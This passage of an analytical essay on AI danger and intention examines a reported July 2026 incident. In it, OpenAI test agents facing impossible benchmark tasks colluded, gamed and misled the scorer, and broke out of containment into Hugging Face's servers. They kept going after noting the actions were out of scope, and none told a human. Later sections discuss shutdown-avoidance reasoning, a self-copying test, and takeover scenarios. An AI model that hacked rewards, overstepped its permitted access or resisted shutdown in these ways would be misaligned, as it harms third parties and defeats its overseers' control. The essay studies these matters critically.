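People outside GM could have stopped it too. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* describes how the road safety regulator also missed the defect. Human restraint worked badly for a decade, but it eventually worked through a lawsuit, an expert who compared two switches, and a criminal investigation, after which GM repaired the cars and paid the victims. GM also dismissed 15 employees.

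Defenders of the argument from missing intentions can fairly say that companies are a weak counterexample because people direct and restrain them. But this doesn't show that AI is safe. If people make companies safer by objecting and refusing orders, a company that replaces them with programs may lose some of that protection. The programs might also refuse harmful orders if trained to, but someone would have to test that.

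The legal remedies also depend on people. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders. Authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace these people. An AI agent can act without a human's approval at the time, and sometimes no identifiable person holds the position that carries responsibility. Ayres and Balkin would look for whoever designed or deployed the agent. That is easy when a company runs it on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but much harder when an unknown person started it and left it running.

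## The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and the data for training and testing them. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had records of what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, so people outside OpenAI could study the case unusually closely.

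Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found when OpenAI let them read the agents' records at its offices. METR and Redwood Research are nonprofits that study AI risk.

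### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking by its models, to measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

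Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, an attacker can't get the flag using only the specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers did not plan this, but it is often hard to tell in advance what an attacker could do with a flaw. One agent eventually concluded that its own task was hopeless because the program discarded everything the flaw produced.

The trouble seems to have started with the impossible tasks. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio's essay in Cybernetic Forests, notes that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

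About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

### From a request for help to a break-in

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, which did not keep their activity separate. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave messages for other agents in the store, and posted a request for ideas. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

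Within hours, the agents had a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. They could have submitted these flags and stopped, but some had read the published paper about ExploitGym. In their reasoning, they assumed that a scorer would also read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents "believed" in it, which we can take to mean at least that they wrote and acted as if it existed.

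So the agents began looking for ways to mislead the scorer. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some looked to Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and shared them.

The next day, agents used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to get further in. More than 90 per cent of the agents then active on the message board joined the attack, and about 700 took part overall. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some internal data and credentials.

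Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave. Most agents gave several reasons.

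| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared tools and credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

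The model classified about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might read another's record to find out how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI's account emphasizes solutions more. But the agents could already work out their flags, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so it makes sense that most were trying to understand the scorer.

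The attack also bears on Saba's claim that language models can't tell whether a step in a plan has worked. The agents got clear feedback on the logins they tried, but an agent could not find out how the scorer treated an answer, because submitting one ended its run. Saba would be right that the agents' plans went wrong where they had no feedback. But their mistake about the scorer made them more dangerous, because they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known how it treated answers.

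### What they wrote about scope and ethics

The agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised they were doing something OpenAI did not intend. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF infra" means Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

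A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. A second noticed that it could delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines and refrained because of the ethical risk, but it went on using stolen credentials. A third considered politely emailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access. It consulted the message board, where another agent vetoed the email as a way of manipulating a real person, even though hundreds of agents were breaking into the company's servers at the time.

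Between three and six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, according to a paraphrase by Wijk and colleagues.

Many agents also helped others to their own disadvantage. Some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them, and agents pressured those with little to lose to try them. One wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining time, but it apparently went ahead because the results would help many others.

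A language model learns from human writing, so what looks like guilt or loyalty in these records may be the model playing a part familiar from that writing. Most of the agents that made ethical remarks carried on, so those remarks were also a poor guide to what the agents did next, and their remarks about the scorer were a much better one.

### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records, most of them far too long for a person to read in that time, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

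OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report and limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning they could quote. The investigators say this left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they had in mind that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

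Under the agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how good OpenAI's safeguards were.

These limits weaken the findings about motives more than the account of what happened. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Hugging Face, investigating separately, had also found some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found.

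### The quarrel over "rogue"

The press called the agents rogue before either report came out. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collects some of the July coverage. The Hill wrote that agents "went rogue", and the Associated Press mentioned the director of *The Terminator*. People who use the word "rogue" and people who object to it don't always mean the same thing by it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) says that the agents had "gone rogue" because they got into another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. This use of "rogue" does not imply anything about whether the agents have minds. The paper also says that they did not copy themselves onto computers outside OpenAI's control.

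In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) takes “rogue” to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited. He was writing mainly about later cases, in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government databases while gathering information. His best argument is that agents will use whatever means are available to finish a task, so a company that doesn't restrict them properly shouldn't blame them.

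In a later post, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that either OpenAI permitted access to Hugging Face or its barriers were inadequate, and that the investigators' agreement kept them from examining the barriers. This is a fair criticism of the investigation. But his claim that the agents were coordinating as instructed conflicts with both reports. OpenAI had trained the main model to cooperate, but it meant to keep these agents apart. The agents also got around OpenAI's controls for keeping them off the internet.

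In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's colourful description of the agents as a civilisation whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves in a conspiracy. She points out that a scientist could describe a virus the same way, because an infection is complex and involves coordination. In her view, OpenAI's explanation of reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication accounts for the agents' behaviour without loyalty or fear of death. She also thinks the dramatic language makes it easy to forget that OpenAI had ignored warning signs.

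Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding "the language of intention, motivation and collaboration" when behaviour is hard to understand without it. He is right about some of that language. We can't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face and not a bank without saying that they were looking for information about the scorer, but calling them brave doesn't help. In making the comparison, Olson also concedes the main point about danger, since a virus can kill people without wanting anything.

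In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's wifi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. Navaroli recommends the Associated Press's advice that journalists explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Stories about AI would be better if more reporters did this.

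The same guidance says that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Navaroli's comparison fits poorly with this, because she explains the child's success partly by "a ton of motivation". A hotel manager who wants to keep children off the network needs to know that they will try to get on. Similarly, OpenAI needed to know that its agents would keep looking for a way to pass, whether or not "motivation" is the right word for it.

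Salvaggio's position is less strict than the title of his August essay suggests. In his later article on AI policy, he says that he often takes the intentional stance himself, and that asking what a model is trying to do can be useful. He objects when designers don't also take the design stance and ask where the "trying" came from. He thinks a strict design stance is mistaken too if it treats a language model as completely predictable.

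The break-in shows why both stances are useful. From the intentional stance, the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that description would have helped someone watching them on 10 July guess what they would do next. From the design stance, OpenAI trained a model to be persistent and cooperative, gave copies of it impossible tasks and let them share a software store. That description shows engineers what to change.

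Salvaggio also argues that the swarm should be pictured as one model run 1,200 times, rather than as 1,200 different minds, which gives the same mistake many chances to happen. This makes the agents' agreement with one another less impressive but no less dangerous, because a company that runs thousands of copies of a model can't count on some of them to object.

### Obedient and extremely dangerous

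An article in Social Europe denies more firmly than Salvaggio does that the agents had goals of their own. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and suggests the ability to refuse a task as a simple test. A person who follows an absurd order has to overcome their own judgement or discomfort, but the article argues that these systems had nothing to overcome, because they had no goals of their own that could conflict with the assigned one. It also argues that real agents would have tried to escape to be free, whereas these broke out to improve their test results.

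The article argues that when some agents refused, this was probably random variation and not a stand on principle, because copies of the same model joined in during other runs. This is plausible, although people also act differently on different days without losing their principles. The article attributes the apparent sacrifices to OpenAI having trained the models to help one another.

That explanation makes it harder to say that the agents served only the goals people had assigned them. Nobody asked an agent to give up its own task so that others could cheat on theirs. The tendency may well have come from training, as Samuel would have expected, but then "assigned" must include things nobody at OpenAI asked for. The agents also broke an explicit instruction to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned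 with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Yet the Social Europe article doesn't treat the lack of real agency as reassuring. It compares the agents to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and calls such a system "an extremely dangerous instrument" that people can't handle safely. It slightly overstates the attack by saying that all 1,200 agents broke into Hugging Face, when about 700 did.

Some people who are willing to say "rogue" agree with much of this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but still considers it misaligned. Professor Justin Cappos, as summarised in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, holds that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless someone trains them not to. None of these writers' concerns depends on the machine having goals of its own.

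Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident a major warning, though she speaks only for herself. Six months earlier, in the typical publicly known case of cheating, a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July more than a thousand agents worked together for days on ways to undermine the scoring. As an experiment, some also altered small parts of the records of their own work to fool an automatic scorer, but people read those records too.

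Cotra's strongest argument is that the agents hardly tried to hide from people, and could easily have hidden if they had been concerned about human reviewers. A later group might hide better, and then nobody would get such a clear warning. She thinks this could eventually lead to agents taking control of an AI company from within. That prediction depends on several further steps, such as the agents evading whatever the company builds to detect them, and the July incident is evidence only about the early steps. Her judgement that the incident was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a takeover is an impression, since nobody can measure this distance.

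Participants in this dispute often confuse three separate questions: whether the agents intended harm, whether harm came from their pursuit of a goal, and who should be held responsible for it.

### Whether the agents intended harm

If the agents have no minds, they intended nothing. If we take their written reasoning as a report of real states of mind, most of them intended to break in but did not want to hurt Hugging Face. They would then resemble a student who breaks into a teacher's office to see how she marks exams, with no wish to hurt her but knowing that the office is private.

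The records contain good evidence that the agents did not aim to cause damage. They copied things that might help them learn about the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues report no general effort to wreck Hugging Face's systems. But this evidence can't show whether the agents' words reflected real intentions, or that the agents would have stopped if passing the test had required serious damage. The investigators did not examine that second question.

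### Whether the harm came from pursuing a goal

The evidence for this is much better. The agents showed persistence. After OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, agents in new runs built another by 8 July. When Hugging Face turned some of them away as bots, they looked for workarounds. The agents also showed plasticity. They worked on several ways at once to mislead the scorer, and different agents found different flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

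They also tended to drop an approach when it stopped looking useful. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments treated Hugging Face's network as a possible route to the programs it had to attack. When the other agents found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing that route. We would expect this if the break-in was a means to an end.

OpenAI had trained the main model during a period when agents were already using a message board, so rebuilding one may have been a habit rather than a new solution. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They joined because others had and because something useful might turn up, which looks more like following a crowd than carrying out a plan. But the group had formed around a search for ways to pass the test, and that search led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

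The harm was modest compared with the deaths from resistant infections. Hugging Face lost control of private code, data and credentials, and its staff had to find and remove the intruders. But the victim was a real company rather than a simulated market. Unlike a falling rock, which does harm by accident, the agents got in because they kept trying until something worked.

So the break-in is a case of harmful pursuit, whether or not the agents had minds. Step 1 of the argument from missing intentions is false if the agents had beliefs, desires or intentions, and step 2 is false if they had none.

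### Who answers for it

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues most directly against talk of machine intentions. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she calls such talk a "convenient framing" for OpenAI, because it absolves the company of responsibility while making its products look extremely powerful. She thinks basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident.

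OpenAI's own report gives her a good deal of support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the signs the company had missed. OpenAI's timeline follows.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Staff saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages a month later |
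| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | The software store failed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, about OpenAI's own data |
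| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI adds that in early July the leaders who handled incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. It admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Khlaaf is right that a company could avoid responsibility by blaming its agents' supposed intentions, but it could do so just as well by saying they have none. Calling the agents mindless does not make the company any more responsible. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests, which is probably accurate but makes the break-in sound a bit like an event outside the company's control.

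Talking about goals can strengthen the case against the company. A farmer whose dog gets out and chases sheep can't excuse himself by saying the dog wanted to. If he knew that, he had more reason to shut the gate. OpenAI had trained a model to persist and had seen agents break out of their restrictions weeks earlier. Their next attempt was more foreseeable to the extent that we can say clearly what they were after.

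People alarmed by the agents can therefore still blame the company. Higgins lists Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, among those who overreacted. Yet Hobbhahn told Scientific American, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

The evidence shows that OpenAI chose the test, the training and the safeguards, and that it had warnings. This is a strong reason to hold the company responsible, and no one in the dispute proposes holding the agents responsible instead. The evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face compensation or broke any law, because that depends on the standard of care a court applies. A court would also want better evidence about the safeguards. The independent investigators had agreed not to assess them, so most of what outsiders know about how the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI.

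## What real intentions would add to the danger

A torpedo, a chess engine and a group of language-model agents all steer towards something, but they differ in how they steer and how much harm they can do. The table compares them with the other cases. In the last column, "own ends" means goals that a system originates rather than ones people assign to it.

| Case | Persistence | Plasticity | Foresight | Concealment | Range of actions | Own ends |
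|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-guided torpedo | High: turns whenever the ship turns | Low: one method from any starting point | None | None | Turning a rudder | No |
| Chess engine | High within a game | High: finds another attack | Many moves ahead | None | Legal chess moves | No |
| Natural selection | Partial: can fail at a large jump in dose | High: many different mutations | None | By accident, as when digital organisms stopped copying themselves in a test | Whatever mutations can produce | No |
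| Pricing programs | High in simulations | Low in Q-learning, which depends on a familiar partner | Little in Q-learning, more in language models | None needed | Setting prices | No |
| Corporation | High, over many years | High, through its staff | Years ahead, through its staff | Yes, through its staff | Very wide | Disputed |
| Language-model agents, July 2026 | High, over several days | High | Some, with a mistake about the scorer | Some, aimed mainly at the scorer | Much of what a person can do from a networked computer | Disputed |

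Six cases picked for their variety can't establish a general rule, but they do count against some popular ones. A system can do harm without foresight, since natural selection has none and still produces the drug resistance behind infections that kill more than a million people a year. Foresight also doesn't always make a system harmful, since Stockfish looks far ahead and does almost no harm. A system evidently doesn't need ends of its own to do harm either, since no system in the table clearly has them.

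The range of actions available to something seems to matter most to how dangerous it is. Bacteria live in and around everybody, a carmaker puts millions of heavy machines on the road, and Stockfish can only move chess pieces. Foresight makes a wide range of actions more dangerous. Doctors combine drugs to take advantage of the fact that natural selection can't plan ahead, but they couldn't rely on that against an opponent that can. Concealment lets harm go on longer. At GM, an ignition switch was changed but its part number wasn't, which kept investigators from learning about the change for years.

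Sienicki and Sienicki arrive at a similar list by thinking about future systems. To examine how an AI acting on its own could threaten civilisation, they consider its capability, autonomy, persistence, strategic competence and access to the outside world, along with the weakness of the safeguards. They don't offer this as a universal checklist, since a person can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. The list doesn't include intention, but persistence and strategic competence might depend on something that functions like an intention, so we need to know what intentions do.

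### Bratman on what intentions do

Michael Bratman set out his theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose a woman decides on Monday to drive to her sister's wedding in Leeds on Saturday. On Bratman's account, her intention does three things that a mere wish to go would not.

- It resists reconsideration. She doesn't reopen the question whenever the forecast changes, though she would if the car broke down.
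- It calls for means. She now has to find a place to stay and somebody to feed the cat.
- It rules out conflicting options. When her manager offers her a Saturday shift, she turns it down without weighing the pay against the wedding.

People need to stick to their plans because they have little time to think and because others have to be able to rely on what they will do. Since the 1980s, programmers have built software on the same pattern. These "belief-desire-intention" programs keep the plans they have adopted and reconsider them only under certain conditions. Programmers can write such a program without assuming that it is conscious.

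Even a thermostat resists reconsideration in a crude way. If it is set to 20 degrees, it might start the boiler at 19.5 and stop it at 20.5, so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. A planning program can need a similar rule. Suppose it can finish a job in two ways, each taking ten days, and switching means starting again. If its estimates are so noisy that the way that looks better changes every three days, and it switches each time, it will never finish. It can avoid this by keeping to the chosen way unless the other looks much better.

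Stockfish doesn't need such a rule. It chooses each move from scratch and still keeps heading for a win, because its score and the position on the board give it all the information it needs. A language model, by contrast, normally starts a new run with no memory of the last one, so it could not keep up a plan across separate runs without some substitute for a lasting intention.

Written notes are a good substitute for real intentions in keeping a plan going. They can guide action even if, as a critic may hold, they have only derived intentionality, as a shopping list does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board in this way, so that one agent could continue what another had begun. Relying on notes does give the agents' operators an advantage, because deleting a system's notes may end a plan that exists nowhere else, whereas a burglar who loses his notebook still remembers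 what he planned.

Looking for ways to reach a goal also doesn't require consciousness, as chess engines and coding agents show. A system that couldn't do this would be much less dangerous. For example, a torpedo that is low on fuel keeps chasing the ship until its fuel runs out, because it can't treat the shortage as a problem to solve.

A room-booking program can rule out conflicting options by refusing to give the same room to two people. Without this function, a system may spend the same money twice or undo its own work. The function also protects other people, because somebody who firmly intends to stay within a rule doesn't reconsider it each time a task gets hard. OpenAI's agents were more dangerous because they lacked such an intention. They wrote down the limits of what they could attack and then went past them. If they had intended, in Bratman's sense, to stay within those limits,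 an impossible task would have ended in failure instead of a break-in.

### Intending harm and merely causing it

The argument from missing intentions is about the intention to do harm, and Bratman also gives an example of what that intention would add. He imagines two bomber pilots. One means to kill children so that the enemy will lose heart and surrender. The other means to destroy a munitions factory, and knows that the bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. Bratman holds that only the first pilot intends the children's deaths.

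The difference affects what each pilot does next. Suppose both are thinking of moving some troops, and learn that the enemy would respond by evacuating the school. The first pilot has to drop the idea because the evacuation would spoil his plan, but the other can go ahead and may be glad that the school would be empty.

A program that intends to harm people will keep acting against them when they find a way to avoid the harm. The program that gave a village's water to a farm, because its score counted only the harvest, would ignore a well that the villagers dug, as long as the well didn't lower the river. A program that aimed to make the villagers thirsty would have to cut off the well too. We should be more afraid of the second program, and to this extent the essay in The Hinternet is right that what an AI wants matters for predicting what it will do.

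But the aim that the second program needs doesn't have to be conscious. Searle himself could imagine mindless robots that hunt people down because somebody programmed them to. A program with an innocent aim can also come to behave like one with a hostile aim if people get in its way, as the villagers would if they tried to shut off the farm's pumps.

### Machines without drives

Someone who dismisses AI risk can concede that machines can pursue goals, but argue that they will have no reason to pursue dangerous ones. People fight for survival and power because evolution gave them the drive to. On this view, machines have no such drives, so they will do their jobs and let us turn them off.

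The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence, like horns, can help an animal survive but does not create a desire to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and that because AI did not evolve by natural selection, its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

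In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2026) defends a similar view. HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Boudry thinks real AI would develop a fear of death only if people let it evolve through blind natural selection. He is responding to Dan Hendrycks, who believes that competition between AI developers already amounts to this. In *The Selfish Machine*, the paper behind the essay, Boudry and Simon Friedrich instead compare AI development to the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems "reproduce" and choose friendly and obedient ones. One sceptic in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey likewise expects AI to resemble dogs, because people bred dogs to serve them.

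The July break-in gives this view some support. An animal with a survival instinct doesn't readily give up its life for strangers, but some agents took risks likely to end their own runs so that others could learn something. If those agents had any drive to survive, it was weak. They still broke into another company's servers, which is the kind of attack a company would want a safety argument to rule out.

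Domestication is also less reassuring than it sounds, because breeders sometimes regret the traits they select for. OpenAI had trained its main model to be persistent, which is useful when a problem is hard but harmful when it is impossible. Developers who select for friendliness may also get systems that are friendly mostly in tests, like Ofria's digital organisms, which were slow mostly when tested.

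### Huemer's narrow path

The philosopher Michael Huemer has a different argument that machines without desires won't wipe us out, but he accepts in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* that they can kill people by mistake. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her six seconds before the crash but didn't recognise her as a person until it was too late. Huemer thinks no attentive human driver would have made that mistake, and worries that a similar error in a weapons system could start a war.

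He argues that extinction is different, because exterminating humanity would take a very complicated plan, with a counter-measure for everything people did to save themselves. Only a tiny number of the sequences of actions a machine could take lead to that outcome, and it is hard to see how a programming error could put a machine on one of them and keep it there. The Uber car failed to brake, but it did not swerve after Herzberg or leave the road to reach her.

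This is a good argument against extinction by accident, and it uses the same test that separates a falling rock from a torpedo. But machines without desires follow narrow paths all the time. Suppose a chess player can force checkmate in five moves, but only one of 30 legal moves works at each turn. A player moving at random would find the whole sequence about once in 24 million attempts (30⁵ is 24,300,000). A chess engine finds it every time, however the opponent replies, because its search keeps it on the path without a literal desire to win.

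Huemer can still point out that programmers gave the chess engine the goal of checkmate, while nobody sensible would give a machine the goal of human extinction. So anyone who disagrees with him has to explain why a machine with an ordinary goal would do anything so extreme.

Huemer adds that people would start with huge advantages over such a machine. He says a genius in a prison cell doesn't get out by being cleverer than the guard. That is often true, and it is a good reason to restrict what a machine can do, but it depends on how secure the prison is. OpenAI's agents also began inside a closed test, and they got out through the shared software store and flaws that the company had missed.

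### Survival as a means

The usual explanation, which Russell shares, is that a machine may seek survival and resources because they help with almost any goal. In his example, a robot that fetches coffee doesn't need a survival instinct to see that "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, imagines a chess computer that concludes it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity.

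To see what the argument requires, suppose Russell's robot scores 1 for bringing the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The effort of disabling the switch lowers its score by 0.02.

expected score if it leaves the switch alone = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

expected score if it disables the switch = 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

A robot that picks the option with the higher score will disable the switch, without any fear of death. But if the kitchen is close and the chance of a shutdown is only 1 per cent, leaving the switch alone scores 0.99, which is more than disabling it scores. Leaving it alone also scores higher if the designers subtract a point for touching the switch. They could instead give the robot the full point whenever somebody turns it off, but they would then have to make sure that getting turned off wasn't an easier way to earn the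 point than making coffee.

So the conclusion holds only if the robot has a way to resist, can predict what will happen if it does, and has more to gain than to lose. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that continued operation or extra resources may become useful to a system, depending on its objective and the constraints around it. Long tasks make a shutdown more likely to matter, and companies want agents that can do long tasks.

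A real drive to survive would be worse in at least one way. The robot in the example has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, whereas HAL would want to go on living after the mission. If Boudry is right that machines lack such a drive, people could reduce the danger by giving them short tasks with a definite end.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has gone further and said of chatbots, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines the test behind this remark. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email saying it would be shut down because the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal. The same email explained how the chatbot could copy itself to a new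 server.

When Quanta's writer asked Hinton whether he thought the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered with the argument about means: any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will see that it needs to survive. This is much weaker than his original claim. The test is consistent with it, but doesn't show how often models would try to save themselves in ordinary use, where nobody tells them that nothing else matters or leaves them instructions for escaping.

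### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Zador and LeCun think intelligence can serve whatever goal people give it. Bostrom agrees, although he is far more worried. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so that a brilliant machine might care only about paperclips. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way this thesis combines with another premise:

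1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think the first is true only of general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding ways to reach a given goal. They compare the two to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

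They argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout would not repair the argument, whichever meaning is chosen. A machine with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals, as people do. An adult who is beating a small child at chess may realise that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. A machine that could do this might also notice that paperclips aren't worth a human life. A purely instrumental machine would never notice this, but it might also never consider anything outside its task. Chess programs already play better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they deal only with the game.

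Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Under the standard argument, they say, this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They consider it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

There is a fairly good reason to draw it, though. Being turned off changes the program's chance of winning, so a program that maximises that chance has to take it into account. The fact that some things matter more than Go doesn't change that chance. The program could represent this fact, and even write an excellent essay about it, and still choose the same move. A follower of David Hume would say the same about people. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press (2015), Humeans think we should change our beliefs when they don't fit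 the world, but that our desires are beyond rational criticism.

Kant's followers disagree, and think that better reasoning also brings better motives. Müller and Cannon don't claim to refute Hume. They accept that a machine might see what is right and lack the motivation to do it, but say that people who rely on this need to argue for it. That is a fair demand, and the July agents now provide some of the evidence for such an argument. They moved between wider and narrower views of their problem, from attacking a program to finding out how someone would mark their answers. Some also remarked that what they were doing was wrong, but most of those carried on. This is only one incident, and the agents were far from superintelligent, but it shows that a system can look beyond its immediate task without revising its goal in response to what it learns.

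Reflection improves people's goals only sometimes, so we can't rely on it. Huemer mentions Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who reportedly had an IQ of 167. Kaczynski had thought a great deal about his goals, and he killed three people with bombs.

Another reply avoids the word "intelligence". The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Power means the same thing in both, so Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't apply. But the second premise is a very strong claim. Anyone who holds it needs to explain why powerful systems would have goals that conflict with ours, and why nobody could correct them.

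Müller and Cannon's argument gives little support to dismissing AI because it lacks a mind. They conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and may even pose a catastrophic risk. Their foot soldier, who never questions an order, is close to what Saba and Searle think a machine is. Müller and Cannon think a machine might be safer if it could step back and ask what is worth doing, which is part of having a mind in the full sense. On their view, real intentions might therefore come with a restraint that a mindless machine lacks.

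### Beliefs and desires by function

So far the discussion has granted that machines have no beliefs or desires. Functionalists may disagree. On a simple version of their view, a belief is a state that responds to evidence and guides action, and a desire is a state that moves a system to bring something about. The July agents wrote that a scorer would read the records of their work, and they tried to pass. On this view, that belief and that desire together explain why they looked for ways to mislead the scorer instead of just handing in the flags they had.

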